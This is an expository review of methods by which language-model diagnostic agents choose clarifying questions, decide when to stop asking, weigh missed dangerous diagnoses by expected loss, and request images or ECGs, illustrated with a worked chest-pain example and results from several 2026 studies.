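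Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM mainly on 20 Questions, the game of guessing an animal, celebrity or object from yes-or-no answers. Across six models, its success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher than that of prompting alone. With GPT-4o guessing animals, prompting succeeded in 45% of games. The success rate was 70% when the model picked the question it judged most informative from BED-LLM's candidates, and 93% when BED-LLM chose by calculating information gain. Without the step that discards hypotheses contradicted by earlier answers, BED-LLM succeeded in only 25% of games, fewer than prompting alone. The calculation therefore depends on the quality of the beliefs it starts from, and the models' unfiltered beliefs often contradicted earlier answers.

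The game has clear answers and a single correct target, and all six models are now old. Zhou and colleagues compared methods on 490 medical cases from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated patient records. The agent started with the patient's age, sex and one positive finding. Using a small Qwen model, it ranked the right disease first in 32.9% of cases when it answered without asking questions. This rose to 65.1% with Uncertainty of Thoughts, after an average of 5.4 questions, and to 87.4% with BED-LLM, after an average of 4.0. Zhou and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own system, so they had no incentive to overstate either result.

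### MedClarify

MedClarify applies information gain to open-ended diagnosis. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, describe four steps that the system repeats at every turn.

1. A language model reads the case so far and lists five candidate diseases, each with a confidence score between 0.1 and 1.
2. The model writes candidate questions. Four of them set the leading diagnosis against each of the other candidates in turn, with the aim of refuting the leader. A fifth explores diseases that are not on the list.
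3. For each question, the model produces two new differentials, one as if the patient had said yes and one as if the patient had said no. The program scores the question from these and asks the one with the highest score.
4. After the real answer, the program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. A disease that has just joined the list starts with the average probability of those already there. The program then flattens the probabilities slightly, so that the leading diagnosis does not run away too early.

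The loop ends after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis passes 0.97 or is more than 0.85 ahead of the second.

The score in step 3 is the diagnostic expected information gain, a weighted sum of three terms:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\,\big[\,0.5\,\mathrm{IG}(q) + 0.35\,\mathrm{Div}(q) + 0.15\,\mathrm{Con}(q)\,\big]$$

$$\mathrm{IG} = H(P) - \left[\tfrac{1}{2}H(P \mid \text{yes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}H(P \mid \text{no})\right]$$

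$$\mathrm{Div} = 1 - \mathrm{similarity}(\text{diagnoses after yes},\ \text{diagnoses after no})$$

$$\mathrm{Con} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\mathrm{Gini}_{\text{yes}}) + (1-\mathrm{Gini}_{\text{no}})\big]$$

IG is the fall in entropy. Div accounts for how closely related the diseases are. MedClarify assigns each disease to its chapter in the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's standard catalogue, and looks up how similar the chapters are. These similarity scores were generated by a language model and include 0.65 for infections and immune disorders and 0.20 for infections and hormonal disorders. A question scores well on Div if a yes and a no lead to different parts of the catalogue, and poorly if it only separates two kinds of pneumonia. Con uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to favour questions that leave the probability spread out. This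 counteracts IG, and Wong and colleagues include it so that the system does not settle on a familiar disease and overlook a rare one.

This version of IG gives yes and no a weight of one half each, however likely each answer is. For the patient with chest pain, this hardly affects the question about pressing, which scores 0.45. But the score for the question about effort drops from 0.15 to −0.01, so asking it would seem slightly worse than asking nothing. Expected information gain is never negative when each answer is weighted by its probability. The equal weights lower the scores of the questions where an unlikely answer would overturn the differential.

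Div would not favor the question about effort, because the similarity is averaged over all pairs of diseases without weighting them by probability. If both answers leave the same three diseases on the list in a different order, both questions get the same Div. Distance in the catalogue also does not reflect danger.

#### What the calculation added

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases: 170 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, 129 from MediQ and 170 from MedQA. In the hardest test, they hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main symptom. A simulated patient with access to the full case answered questions. One comparison system gave a diagnosis immediately. Another asked up to ten questions, guided only by a prompt to rule out diseases on the differential. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, and the table gives top-1 accuracy.

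| Cases | Diagnosis at once | Unguided questions | MedClarify | Diagnosis at once from the complete case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Challenge | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

MedClarify's average gain was 26.9 percentage points over diagnosing immediately but only 5.7 points over unguided questioning, so about four fifths of the improvement came from asking questions at all. Some of the 5.7 points may come from the Bayesian updating rather than the choice of questions, since Wong and colleagues attribute the faster fall in entropy to both. The results were close to what the same model achieved with the complete case, so better questions could improve this model's results only slightly.

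On the 129 MediQ cases, the advantage was 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 (from 48.1% to 50.4%, or about three patients). A stronger model may already choose good questions without the calculation, but one comparison on so few cases cannot establish that.

In one published dialogue, a 50-year-old man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour, and the correct diagnosis is acute pancreatitis. The unguided system asked about breathlessness, palpitations, swollen legs and pain in the left arm, and diagnosed acute coronary syndrome after ten questions. MedClarify asked about pain spreading to his back, vomiting and recent alcohol use, and correctly diagnosed pancreatitis. It found a disease outside the heart and lungs because it tried to refute its leading diagnosis.

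MedClarify's confidence was also better calibrated, meaning that it was closer to the share of cases in which the system was right. Wong and colleagues grouped the diagnoses by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 0.16 for MedClarify and 0.37 for unguided questioning, which often stayed confident when it was wrong. An average gap of 16 percentage points is still large for a system that uses its confidence to decide when to stop asking questions.

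This method of choosing questions depends on patients who give clear answers. The simulated patient answered from the case file, giving one fact per question, and the scoring step considers only yes and no answers. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that real patients hedge, contradict themselves and volunteer information nobody asked for, and that their results may therefore be too optimistic. MedClarify leaves uninformative answers, such as "I am not sure", out of the case summary. The summary would therefore omit that the patient who rarely exerts himself cannot say whether effort brings on his pain.

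### Training a model to ask

Calculating information gain requires running the model many times per turn. MedClarify, for example, generates ten imagined differentials to choose one question. Training can move this work to before the consultation. In reinforcement learning, the model conducts practice consultations, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Deciding what to reward is the difficult part.

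The simplest approach is to reward a correct final decision and deduct a little for every question. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using simulations simple enough to compute the best possible sequence of questions. In one, the agent works up chest or abdominal pain by requesting any of 18 findings, each present or absent, before choosing what to do. The best strategy requests 3.9 findings on average. The language model, MedGemma 4B, requested 2.5 before training and 1.8 after, yet its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285. It had learned that a middling decision after one or two questions is good enough for most patients.

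In one emergency case, the best strategy requests four findings and then orders emergency treatment. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital. Its score on high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but the test included only two such cases, so the drop illustrates a danger without showing how large it is. A second simulation, about medication refills, had seven high-risk cases and showed the same pattern. A model that had first learned from good examples asked 2.8 questions on average. After it was trained with rewards for outcomes, it asked 1.3, and its high-risk score fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

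Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for every fall in entropy:

$$R = U - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t \big(H_{t-1} - H_t\big)$$

$U$ is the value of the final decision for that patient, $n$ is the number of questions, and $\lambda$ sets how much a fall in entropy counts. In the chest and abdominal pain simulation, the average score rose to 0.313 and the high-risk score returned to its level before training, but the model still asked only 2.1 questions. The right $\lambda$ also varied with the task, so it needs tuning for each kind of decision. In a simulation about anticoagulant doses, where the best strategy is to ask roughly three questions, the trained model asked 1.2 with a small $\lambda$ and 4.1 with a large one. A reward for information helps, but it counts a fall in entropy the same however dangerous the possible diagnoses are.

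ProMed rewards the facts that a question brings in, weighted by importance. Ding and colleagues split each exam case into single facts and give each fact a Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. Take every possible subset of the other facts, add the fact in question, and see how much the model's probability for the correct answer rises (on a logarithmic scale). The weighted average of these rises is the fact's value. This matters for a disease such as appendicitis, where a raised white cell count, tenderness in the lower right abdomen and pain when the doctor releases pressure on it are much more telling together than singly. The reward for question $q_t$ is then

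$$\mathrm{SIG}(q_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[k_i(t) - k_i(t-1)\big]$$

where $w_i$ is the fact's weight, derived from its Shapley value, and $k_i(t)$ is 1 if the model's summary of the patient contains the fact after turn $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation needs the full case and the correct answer, so it works only in training.

With three small models and two exam sets, ProMed raised accuracy by an average of about 14 percentage points over answering immediately. The 6.29% gain that Ding and colleagues report over the next-best method is relative, equivalent to about three percentage points. The Shapley weights contributed little on familiar material. Removing them lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedQA from 55.6% to 54.6%, whereas skipping the earlier training on good example dialogues lowered it to 35.6%. Clinicians rated the model's questions more strictly than the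 automatic raters did, but agreed that training had improved them. The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On a general set of non-medical questions, it correctly classified only 34% of the clear ones as needing no clarification, compared with 48% before training.

Larger efforts reward other things again:

- *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained in separate stages for inquiry, laboratory testing and diagnosis, using weighted checklists that a language model marks. In a quarter of the practice consultations, the patient interrupts with a question, often an anxious one. The model scored 74.9 for inquiry on its developers' own benchmark, above GPT-5.2 and the human experts they tested.
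- *MedAction* (2026) covers the choice of tests. The model gets credit for a test only if the result does not then move its leading diagnosis further from the truth. Compared with a reward for ordering the same tests as the original doctors, this cut the share of tests followed by a worse belief from 15.2% to 4.6%.
- *ResidencyRL* (2026) reports training in simulated clinics. When the model took its own history and then named the disease in free text, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. The difference was not statistically significant. The gain was smaller, 1.2 points, when the model received a summary and chose from a list.

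The last result is weak evidence that training improved the questioning and not just medical knowledge. None of these studies compares a trained model with a calculation such as BED-LLM's on the same large model, so it is still unclear which approach is better for the same amount of computation.

### Wording, burden and order

The formula for information gain includes the chance of each answer under each disease, but not the wording of the question. "Is the discomfort reproducible on palpation?" and "Does it hurt when you press there?" ask for the same fact and get the same score if the model assigns them the same chances, but a patient may understand only the second. If four patients in ten misunderstand the first version and answer at random, its real gain is 0.15 bits instead of 0.46, no better than the question about effort. The program could in principle allow for this by adjusting the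 chances, but they come from a language model reasoning about diseases, and testing with a simulated patient that has read the case file won't reveal the problem. In the pancreatitis dialogue, MedClarify asked the man whether the strength of his pulse differed between his arms, which few people at home could answer.

Wording can also bias the answer, as when "You don't get it on the stairs, do you?" invites a no. A program that considers only two possible answers cannot properly estimate the value of an open question such as "What does the pain feel like?" Many doctors begin with such questions, which may bring out several facts at once. MedClarify asked this man about the quality of his pain only in its seventh question, and gave him three options to choose from.

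Burden is easier to put into a formula, at least roughly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, estimate how much the answer to a question would improve the final decision and subtract a cost $c$ for the user's time and effort:

$$\text{net value}(q) = \text{value of information}(q) - c$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a net value above zero. Because the value of a decision depends on what is at stake, this approach can account for harm, which entropy cannot. But $c$ is the same for every question, even though patients would find a question about sexual partners, or one that sends them to look for last year's blood results, more burdensome than one about stairs. Huang and colleagues also treat all questions as equally burdensome, and list this as a limitation of their study.

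The order of questions matters partly for the same reason. In a published dialogue about joint pain, the unguided system asked a 27-year-old woman about genital discharge in its second question and unprotected sex in its fifth. Both questions are medically reasonable, since gonorrhoea can cause joint pain. But a patient who came about her wrists may well become guarded, making her later answers less reliable too. Scoring each question separately leaves out its effect on the rest of the conversation.

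The order of questions also matters medically, because one finding can determine which question makes sense next. With pelvic pain, for instance, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Huang and colleagues built test cases from such diagnostic pathways in guidelines and textbooks. Models that followed the pathway's order when asking questions reached the right conclusion more often, even among conversations in which the model gathered every fact it needed.

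## When the agent should stop asking, and how the danger of a missed disease counts

Every method of choosing questions also needs a rule for when to stop asking and give a diagnosis. An agent that stops before it has the facts that separate the leading diagnosis from the others can send home a patient who is having a heart attack. Continuing to ask when no answer would change what happens next wastes the patient's time and can also make the diagnosis worse.

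### Committing too early and asking for too long

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, measured both errors with a test in which the model could not choose its questions. They split 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and showed them to the model one at a time. After each observation, the model either waited for the next or picked one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other language models had marked the earliest point where the evidence ruled out all nine wrong diagnoses, and the team kept only cases where all three agreed.

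Qwen3-8B, a small model, committed before that point in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less often (24.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash), but they often kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered. Letting models reason at length before each decision made them commit early far more often. All seven models tested this way did so in at least 94% of cases, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 72.9% to 36.8%.

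When Feng and colleagues held back the early diagnoses until the marked point, accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but used it too soon. Doctors apply a less strict standard than the marked point, because they often begin treatment before excluding every alternative. Some of the early diagnoses might therefore be reasonable in a clinic, but the loss of accuracy shows that many were not.

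Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, found that 11 models also answered too early, despite explicit instructions to wait until they had enough information. More than 55% of answers came within the first two turns, and laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer. On one set of exam cases, GPT-5-mini's first answer was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% when the team withheld the diagnostic question until the last turn. Developers can apply this by asking the model for a final diagnosis only after a separate check has passed.

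How hastily models answer also depends on how alarming the case looks. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, gave five leading models health questions that lacked important context. The models answered inappropriately in 5% to 36% of cases when the question contained an obvious sign of danger, and in 73% to 96% when it contained none. This puts the patient with chest pain at risk, because burning pain and antacids sound harmless until the agent asks about exertion. A prompt telling the models to seek clarification and escalate urgent cases reduced inappropriate answers by only 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 questions.

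Requiring more questions is not a good remedy either. In one psychiatric interview from *DIPSY* (2026), the agent's list of candidate disorders matched the reference list from the fifth turn onward, yet the agent used all 20 turns, and many of the later questions did not help distinguish the candidates. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated patients with one to four diseases. No model named the exact set of diseases in more than 10% of consultations, and further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses. The models kept asking about the disease that the opening complaint suggested, so they tended to identify a second disease only if an already known finding pointed to it.

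### Asking the model, or setting a confidence threshold

AMIE uses a language model to decide when to stop asking questions. One module checks whether the agent can end history taking, and a second checks whether the differential is ready to present. Saab and colleagues write that the first check includes whether there is enough information to formulate a reasonable differential. That condition is easy to meet for the patient with chest pain, because reflux, strain and acute coronary syndrome already form a reasonable differential before the agent has asked whether exertion brings on the pain. The second check, which follows the validation questions, may catch the omission. But both checks depend on a model's judgment, so nobody can calculate beforehand how much danger can remain when AMIE stops asking.

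Models are also unreliable judges of whether they know enough. Huang and colleagues found that models underestimated how many facts were missing from puzzles, and that the same models often stopped asking before they had those facts. In arithmetic problems, limiting a model to one question per turn often made it give up early and guess.

Some systems replace this judgment about when to stop with a confidence threshold. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a team of agents that ends the consultation when the diagnosing agent reports at least 95% confidence. *MoBayes* (2026) has a more careful version, in which a separate program calculates the probabilities and the language model only words the questions and interprets the answers. After asking a minimum number of questions, the program gives the leading diagnosis as soon as its probability passes the threshold. If it runs out of questions first,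 it gives no diagnosis.

Even with perfect probabilities, a threshold can make the agent stop too early or too late, because it depends only on the probability of the leading diagnosis and doesn't depend on which diseases share the rest. Suppose the agent commits when the leading diagnosis reaches 80%. If it asks the patient whether pressing on his chest reproduces the pain and he says no, reflux rises to 82% and the agent commits, although the probability of a heart emergency is still 14%. If it instead asks whether the pain comes with effort and he says no, the probability of the emergency drops to 2.5%, but the agent keeps asking because reflux is only at 67.5%.

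The probabilities are often inaccurate too. Feng and colleagues compared the models' confidence when committing to a diagnosis with their accuracy. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 31 percentage points, and 74 when it reasoned at length.

### EviDx and the amount of evidence

Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, add a test of how much the agent has looked at. Their agent works from a written patient record divided into sections, such as family history, laboratory results and imaging, and opens them one request at a time. At each step it reports a probability for every disease on its differential. When it tries to finish, a program called the observer allows it to do so only if two conditions hold:

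$$H(t) < \tau_H(t) \quad\text{and}\quad V(t) > \tau_V(t)$$

Here $H(t)$ is the entropy of the reported probabilities at step $t$, and $V(t)$ is the share of available sections that the agent has opened. The limits $\tau_H$ and $\tau_V$ loosen over time so that the agent does not get stuck on a hard case. After step 5, the observer raises the entropy limit $\tau_H$ by 0.05 bits per step. After step 10, it lowers the required share of sections $\tau_V$ by one percentage point per step, to a minimum of 10%. The agent must stop after 50 steps even if it has not met these limits.

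One patient had anaemia and hidden bleeding in the gut. The cause was a Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch in the intestine, but a scan for it had come back negative. Without the observer, a small model relied on the negative scan and gave the wrong diagnosis. With the observer, the model's first attempt to finish failed both conditions, because its entropy was 1.16 bits, above the limit of 1.15, and it had opened too few sections. After further checks, its entropy fell to 0.88 bits, the observer let it finish, and the diagnosis was correct.

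The overall benefit was less clear. Zeng and colleagues tested seven models on 100 cases from each of three datasets, with and without the observer. On cases from the journal *JAMA*, the observer raised multiple-choice accuracy from 59% to 63% for GPT-5.2 and from 30% to 44% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Accuracy did not fall in any of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero in only three of them.

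The rule counts sections regardless of whether they matter. An agent could meet the requirement by reading about the chest-pain patient's allergies, operations and family history without learning whether physical effort brings on the pain. A conversation with a patient also has no fixed set of sections, so developers would have to define which topics count toward the requirement.

### The expected loss for the patient with chest pain

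Unlike these rules, expected loss distinguishes a missed muscle strain from a missed heart attack. It is the average harm of a decision, with each possible error weighted by its probability and seriousness.

Suppose the agent can either send the patient home with advice or refer him to an emergency department. Let sending home a patient with acute coronary syndrome cost 100, and referring a patient without it cost 8, for the wasted journey, the tests and the worry. (These costs are invented, like the probabilities.) If $p$ is the probability of acute coronary syndrome, then

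$$\text{loss(home)} = 100\,p, \qquad \text{loss(refer)} = 8\,(1-p)$$

Sending the patient home and referring him have equal expected losses when the probability of the emergency is $p = 8/108$, or 7.4%. Above that, the agent should refer. The patient starts at 10%, so the expected loss is 10 for sending him home and 7.2 for referring him. If the agent asks no questions, it should therefore refer him, even though the emergency is the least likely of the three diagnoses.

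A question is useful if its answer could lead to a better decision:

| Question and answer | Chance of the answer | Acute coronary syndrome | Loss if sent home | Loss if referred | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing: yes | 0.34 | 0.029 | 2.94 | 7.76 | Home |
| Pressing: no | 0.66 | 0.136 | 13.64 | 6.91 | Refer |
| Effort: yes | 0.20 | 0.400 | 40.00 | 4.80 | Refer |
| Effort: no | 0.80 | 0.025 | 2.50 | 7.80 | Home |

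Weighting the loss of the better decision by the chance of each answer gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pressing:}\quad & 0.34 \times 2.94 + 0.66 \times 6.91 = 5.56\\
\text{effort:}\quad & 0.20 \times 4.80 + 0.80 \times 2.50 = 2.96
\end{aligned}
$$

Asking about effort lowers the expected loss by 4.24, compared with 1.64 for asking about pressing. Pressing ranked higher by information gain, at 0.46 bits compared with 0.15 for effort.

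The agent can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. Under the net-value rule of Dong and colleagues, it should ask another question only if that lowers the expected loss by more than the burden of asking. Suppose the patient says that effort does not bring on the pain. Asking about pressing would then move the probability of the emergency from 2.5% to either 0.7% or 3.4%. Both are below 7.4%, so the agent would send him home whatever he answered, and it can stop asking. If effort does bring on the pain, the probability stays above 7.4% with either answer about pressing, so the question is again useless and the agent refers him.

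The question about pressing would still have an information gain of 0.46 bits after a no, because it helps distinguish reflux from strain. That distinction would matter if the agent also had to choose between an antacid and a painkiller, so the value of a question depends on which decisions the developers include. The two measures also disagree if the agent starts with pressing and the patient says yes. Asking about effort would then gain only 0.04 bits, but it would lower the expected loss by a further 0.94, because a yes would change the decision back to a referral.

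An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too soon, because two answers together may change a decision that neither would change alone. The agent can avoid this by considering whole sequences of questions, but this takes more computation.

### CaRDI

CaRDI, a system Zhou and colleagues published in August 2026, plans ahead in this way and uses one estimate of loss to decide both what to ask and when to stop. Its diagnostic belief is the probability that each disease is the main diagnosis. Its safety belief measures how strongly each disease belongs on the differential, even if it is unlikely to be the answer. CaRDI updates both by Bayes' rule after every reply. When it stops, it returns the leading diagnosis and a protected set, which contains that diagnosis and every disease whose safety belief is above a threshold.

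The loss has two equal parts:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{leading diagnosis wrong}\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega, \qquad \Omega = \frac{\sum_{y \notin \Gamma} \kappa(y)\,g(y)}{\sum_{y} \kappa(y)\,g(y)}$$

The first part is one half if the leading diagnosis is wrong and zero if it is right. The second depends on which diseases are missing from the protected set $\Gamma$. Each case in the dataset comes with a reference differential, in which disease $y$ has weight $g(y)$. The severity weight $\kappa(y)$ is 2 for severe diseases and 1 for the rest, so $\Omega$ is the severity-weighted share of the reference differential that CaRDI has left out of $\Gamma$.

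#### Correcting an optimistic estimate

CaRDI has to estimate the loss from its own beliefs because the right answer is not available during a consultation. The estimate may be too low, so Zhou and colleagues correct it with conformal calibration, which uses a system's past errors to set a safety margin.

For each number of questions asked, they recorded how far the true loss exceeded the estimate in 441 cases with known answers. They sorted the 441 differences from smallest to largest and took the 398th, which is at least as large as about 90% of them. CaRDI adds this margin, unless it is negative, to its estimate for every new patient who has been asked the same number of questions. If new patients resemble the 441, the true loss will be no higher than the corrected estimate at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the beliefs are poor, because poor beliefs produce a larger margin.

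The guarantee applies to the average over patients, not to each patient. It also assumes a fixed number of questions, and the questions in the calibration cases were chosen at random, whereas CaRDI chooses both what to ask and when to stop. The guarantee still held in the test. The true loss exceeded the estimate in 6.9% of cases when CaRDI committed, compared with 37.4% for a version without the correction, which also stopped earlier.

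#### Searching over asking and committing

At each turn, CaRDI compares committing now with asking one of up to eight questions. For each question, it simulates the possible answers, updates both beliefs after each one, and again considers whether to ask or commit. It looks two questions ahead, adds 0.02 to the loss for every question, and takes the action with the lowest expected total. CaRDI may commit after one answer but ask again after another, so a question's value depends partly on how soon it could end the consultation.

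#### What the tests found

On the 490 DDXPlus cases, CaRDI reached about 96% top-1 accuracy with an average of about 3.6 questions, while BED-LLM reached 87% with 4.0. Among the 115 patients whose main diagnosis was severe, CaRDI's leading diagnosis was wrong in at most 4% of cases and BED-LLM's in 8.7%.

To test planning by clinical loss, Zhou and colleagues compared CaRDI with a version that planned by entropy but was otherwise the same. Planning by clinical loss lowered that loss by 21.5%, from 0.075 to 0.059. The share of cases in which the final list missed at least one severe disease from the reference differential also fell, from 39.0% to 29.9%. Top-1 accuracy was about the same, at 96.4% with clinical loss and 96.6% with entropy, so weighing the danger improved the list of alternatives but had little effect on the leading diagnosis.

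CaRDI's high accuracy probably comes largely from the data. It learned how common each disease is, and how often patients with it give each answer, from 100,000 DDXPlus training records, and the test cases come from the same synthetic dataset. The language model contributes very little because its output has a weight of only 0.02 in the initial belief, which helps explain why three different models gave almost identical results. A clinic would seldom have such exact figures for its own patients, and CaRDI's margin of safety would no longer be reliable if those patients differed from the calibration cases.

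The protected set is also long, averaging 15.2 of the 49 possible diseases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this length accounts for much of why CaRDI's loss is lower than other systems'. When they limited every list to three diseases, CaRDI's loss was about 13% below ACTMED's, whose lists had averaged 3.8 diseases. Even with lists averaging 15 diseases, CaRDI left out a severe disease in three out of ten cases.

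### Who sets the severity weights

Zhou and colleagues used the dataset's labels to identify severe diseases and fixed their weight at 2 before testing. They acknowledge that such weights only approximate clinical consequences. Compared with equal weights, the double weight reduced the part of the omission score due to severe diseases by 8.5% and left accuracy unchanged.

A weight of 2 is small. Suppose the reference differential for the patient with chest pain is 0.60 reflux, 0.30 strain and 0.10 acute coronary syndrome, and only the last is severe. Omitting acute coronary syndrome gives an $\Omega$ of 0.2/1.1, or 0.18. Omitting the strain gives 0.3/1.1, or 0.27, so CaRDI's penalty is smaller for missing the emergency. The weight would have to be above 3 to reverse this. The other half of the loss has no severity weight, so it penalizes mistaking a heart attack for reflux as much as mistaking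 reflux for a strain.

The weights also determine when the agent stops asking. In the earlier calculation, a missed emergency had a weight of 100, and the agent sent the patient home once he said that effort did not bring on his pain, although one in forty such patients has the emergency. Raising the weight to 500 lowers the threshold for referral from 7.4% to 1.6%. Given the same answers, the agent should then refer him unless pressing reproduces his pain. Asking about pressing, which the agent could skip before, now lowers the expected loss by 1.45.

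Medical knowledge alone is not enough to decide whether the number should be 100 or 500. The right number depends on how much harm a delay does, how crowded the emergency department is, how far away the patient lives and how much risk he is willing to take. Developers currently choose it, though patients and clinicians have a good claim to a say. If the weight is explicit, they can at least see it and dispute it. AMIE's decision module also trades off missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals whenever it decides it has enough information, but the relative weight is hidden in the language model.

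### Dangerous misses in real emergency records

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted missed dangerous diagnoses separately from accuracy, using records of real emergency patients with chest pain. The agent starts with the information available on arrival. It pays a listed price for each examination or test and receives the patient's recorded result. It decides when to give a diagnosis, within a limit of 20 steps. Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 400 patients. Of these patients, 139 had a time-critical diagnosis such as a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows four of the ten models.

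| Model | Mean score | Median cost of tests | Median steps | Time-critical diagnoses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3.33 | $105 | 4 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.25 | $374 | 6 | 24.5% |
| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 3.08 | $420 | 8 | 25.9% |
| Lingshu-32B | 2.73 | $326 | 8 | 45.3% |

Qwen3.8-27B had the best score of the ten models and stopped soonest, but it missed dangerous diagnoses in eight more patients than the runner-up. That difference could be chance, but a developer who looked only at score and cost would choose Qwen3.8-27B without noticing the possible loss of safety. Lingshu-32B took twice as many steps and missed the largest number of dangerous diagnoses, so a longer investigation does not by itself protect patients. Every model missed at least 24% of the time-critical diagnoses. The strongest commercial models were not tested and may do better.

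### Benchmarks that reward a guess

If an agent diagnosed reflux in every patient who fits our example's starting probabilities, it would be right six times in ten without asking anything, but it would send home every patient with a heart emergency. Benchmarks that test questioning have a similar weakness, because a model can get many cases right without asking anything. On MediQ, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that Huang and colleagues tested got 58% to 69% of cases right from the opening information alone, depending on the part of the dataset, and 86% to 91% from the complete information.

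For this model, then, perfect questioning could add only 22 to 28 percentage points, because an agent that answers at once already gets most of the marks. Final accuracy also depends on how well the model guesses and interprets answers, as well as on what it asks. CaRDI's accuracy on MediQ was 66.9% after about six questions, which is within the range that the Qwen model reached with none. CaRDI used a smaller model and a different selection of cases, so its questions may still have helped, but a score of 67% is a poor measure of how well an agent asks questions.

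Huang and colleagues designed their own test to keep models from scoring well by guessing. Each problem appears several times with the same opening information but a different hidden answer. In their example, the opening information is that an animal can swim, and the answer could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. A model that always answers dolphin is right one time in four. They also record whether the facts the model has collected leave only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it then gives. One question about gills identifies the shark, but identifying the penguin takes three questions, so no fixed number of questions is right for every case.

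This measure is hard to apply to medicine, where the facts seldom leave exactly one possible disease, so someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), psychiatrists mark the earliest point in each case at which they consider the information sufficient for a diagnosis, and the model's stopping point is compared with theirs. For a patient with chest pain, whoever makes this judgment would also have to decide how small the chance of a heart emergency must be before the agent may stop.

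## How the agent requests and reads images, documents and tests

The patient with chest pain can say whether climbing stairs brings it on, but he can't describe the electrical activity of his heart. AMIE can therefore ask for artifacts, which are pieces of evidence other than the conversation. Saab and colleagues built it to handle three kinds: skin photographs, heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) and clinical documents such as blood results. They chose these because a patient at home may well have them. Most people can photograph a rash or scan a letter, and some consumer devices record an ECG.

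### From a gap to a request

AMIE decides whether to request an artifact in the same step that turns gaps in the patient profile into questions. If the patient reports a rash, AMIE asks for photographs. If the symptoms suggest a heart problem, it asks for any ECG the patient has. If the patient doesn't have one, AMIE must either decide without it or send the patient somewhere that can record one.

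In one published consultation, an actor plays a 31-year-old woman with bumps on her forearm. AMIE asks her to describe them, and she says they are small, round, smooth and skin-coloured, each with a tiny dent in the middle. AMIE calls the dent a key detail and asks whether the bumps have changed and whether she has used new soaps or lotions. It does not ask for a picture until its third message. It correctly gives molluscum contagiosum, a viral skin infection, as its leading diagnosis. A central dent is typical of that infection, so her description already suggested the diagnosis, and the photograph was mainly a check on that description.

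One photograph may not be enough, because poor light distorts colour and a view from straight above can hide whether a spot is raised. AMIE can ask for a photograph with better lighting or from a different angle. It can also ask for an older photograph to see how the rash has changed over time.

AMIE can lose track of a request that is only partly met, as it did in the consultation about the itchy rash. It asked for pictures of the patient's hands and waist, but its state marked the gap as resolved when only pictures of the hands had been recorded. The state had a single entry for "images of the rash" instead of one for each site, so AMIE had no reminder to ask again. The missing picture probably mattered little here, since the hands are a common site for scabies.

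### Describing before diagnosing

When an artifact arrives, AMIE's instructions tell the model to describe it in detail. For skin, the description covers the form of the spots, their colour and how they are distributed over the body. For a heart tracing, it covers the heart rate, the rhythm, and the main waves and intervals. (A tracing plots the heart's electrical signal against time. Each beat leaves a series of waves, and the intervals between them show how long the signal takes to pass through the heart.)

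The findings then become part of the dialogue history, which AMIE uses to update the profile and the differential. AMIE also cites findings, such as the circular shape of a rash, as evidence when it gives the patient each diagnosis, and includes them in its form for clinicians.

Saab and colleagues did not test the description step on its own, but there are good reasons to expect it to help. A language model generates each part of its answer from the text before it, so a model that has first written down the rhythm and the intervals can use them when it names a disease. A model that goes straight to a name may choose whatever disease the picture most resembles. A fixed list of features also makes the model report findings that count against its leading diagnosis. A description is also easier to check than a diagnosis, because a patient can see whether her spots form a line even if she can't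 judge whether "scabies" is right.

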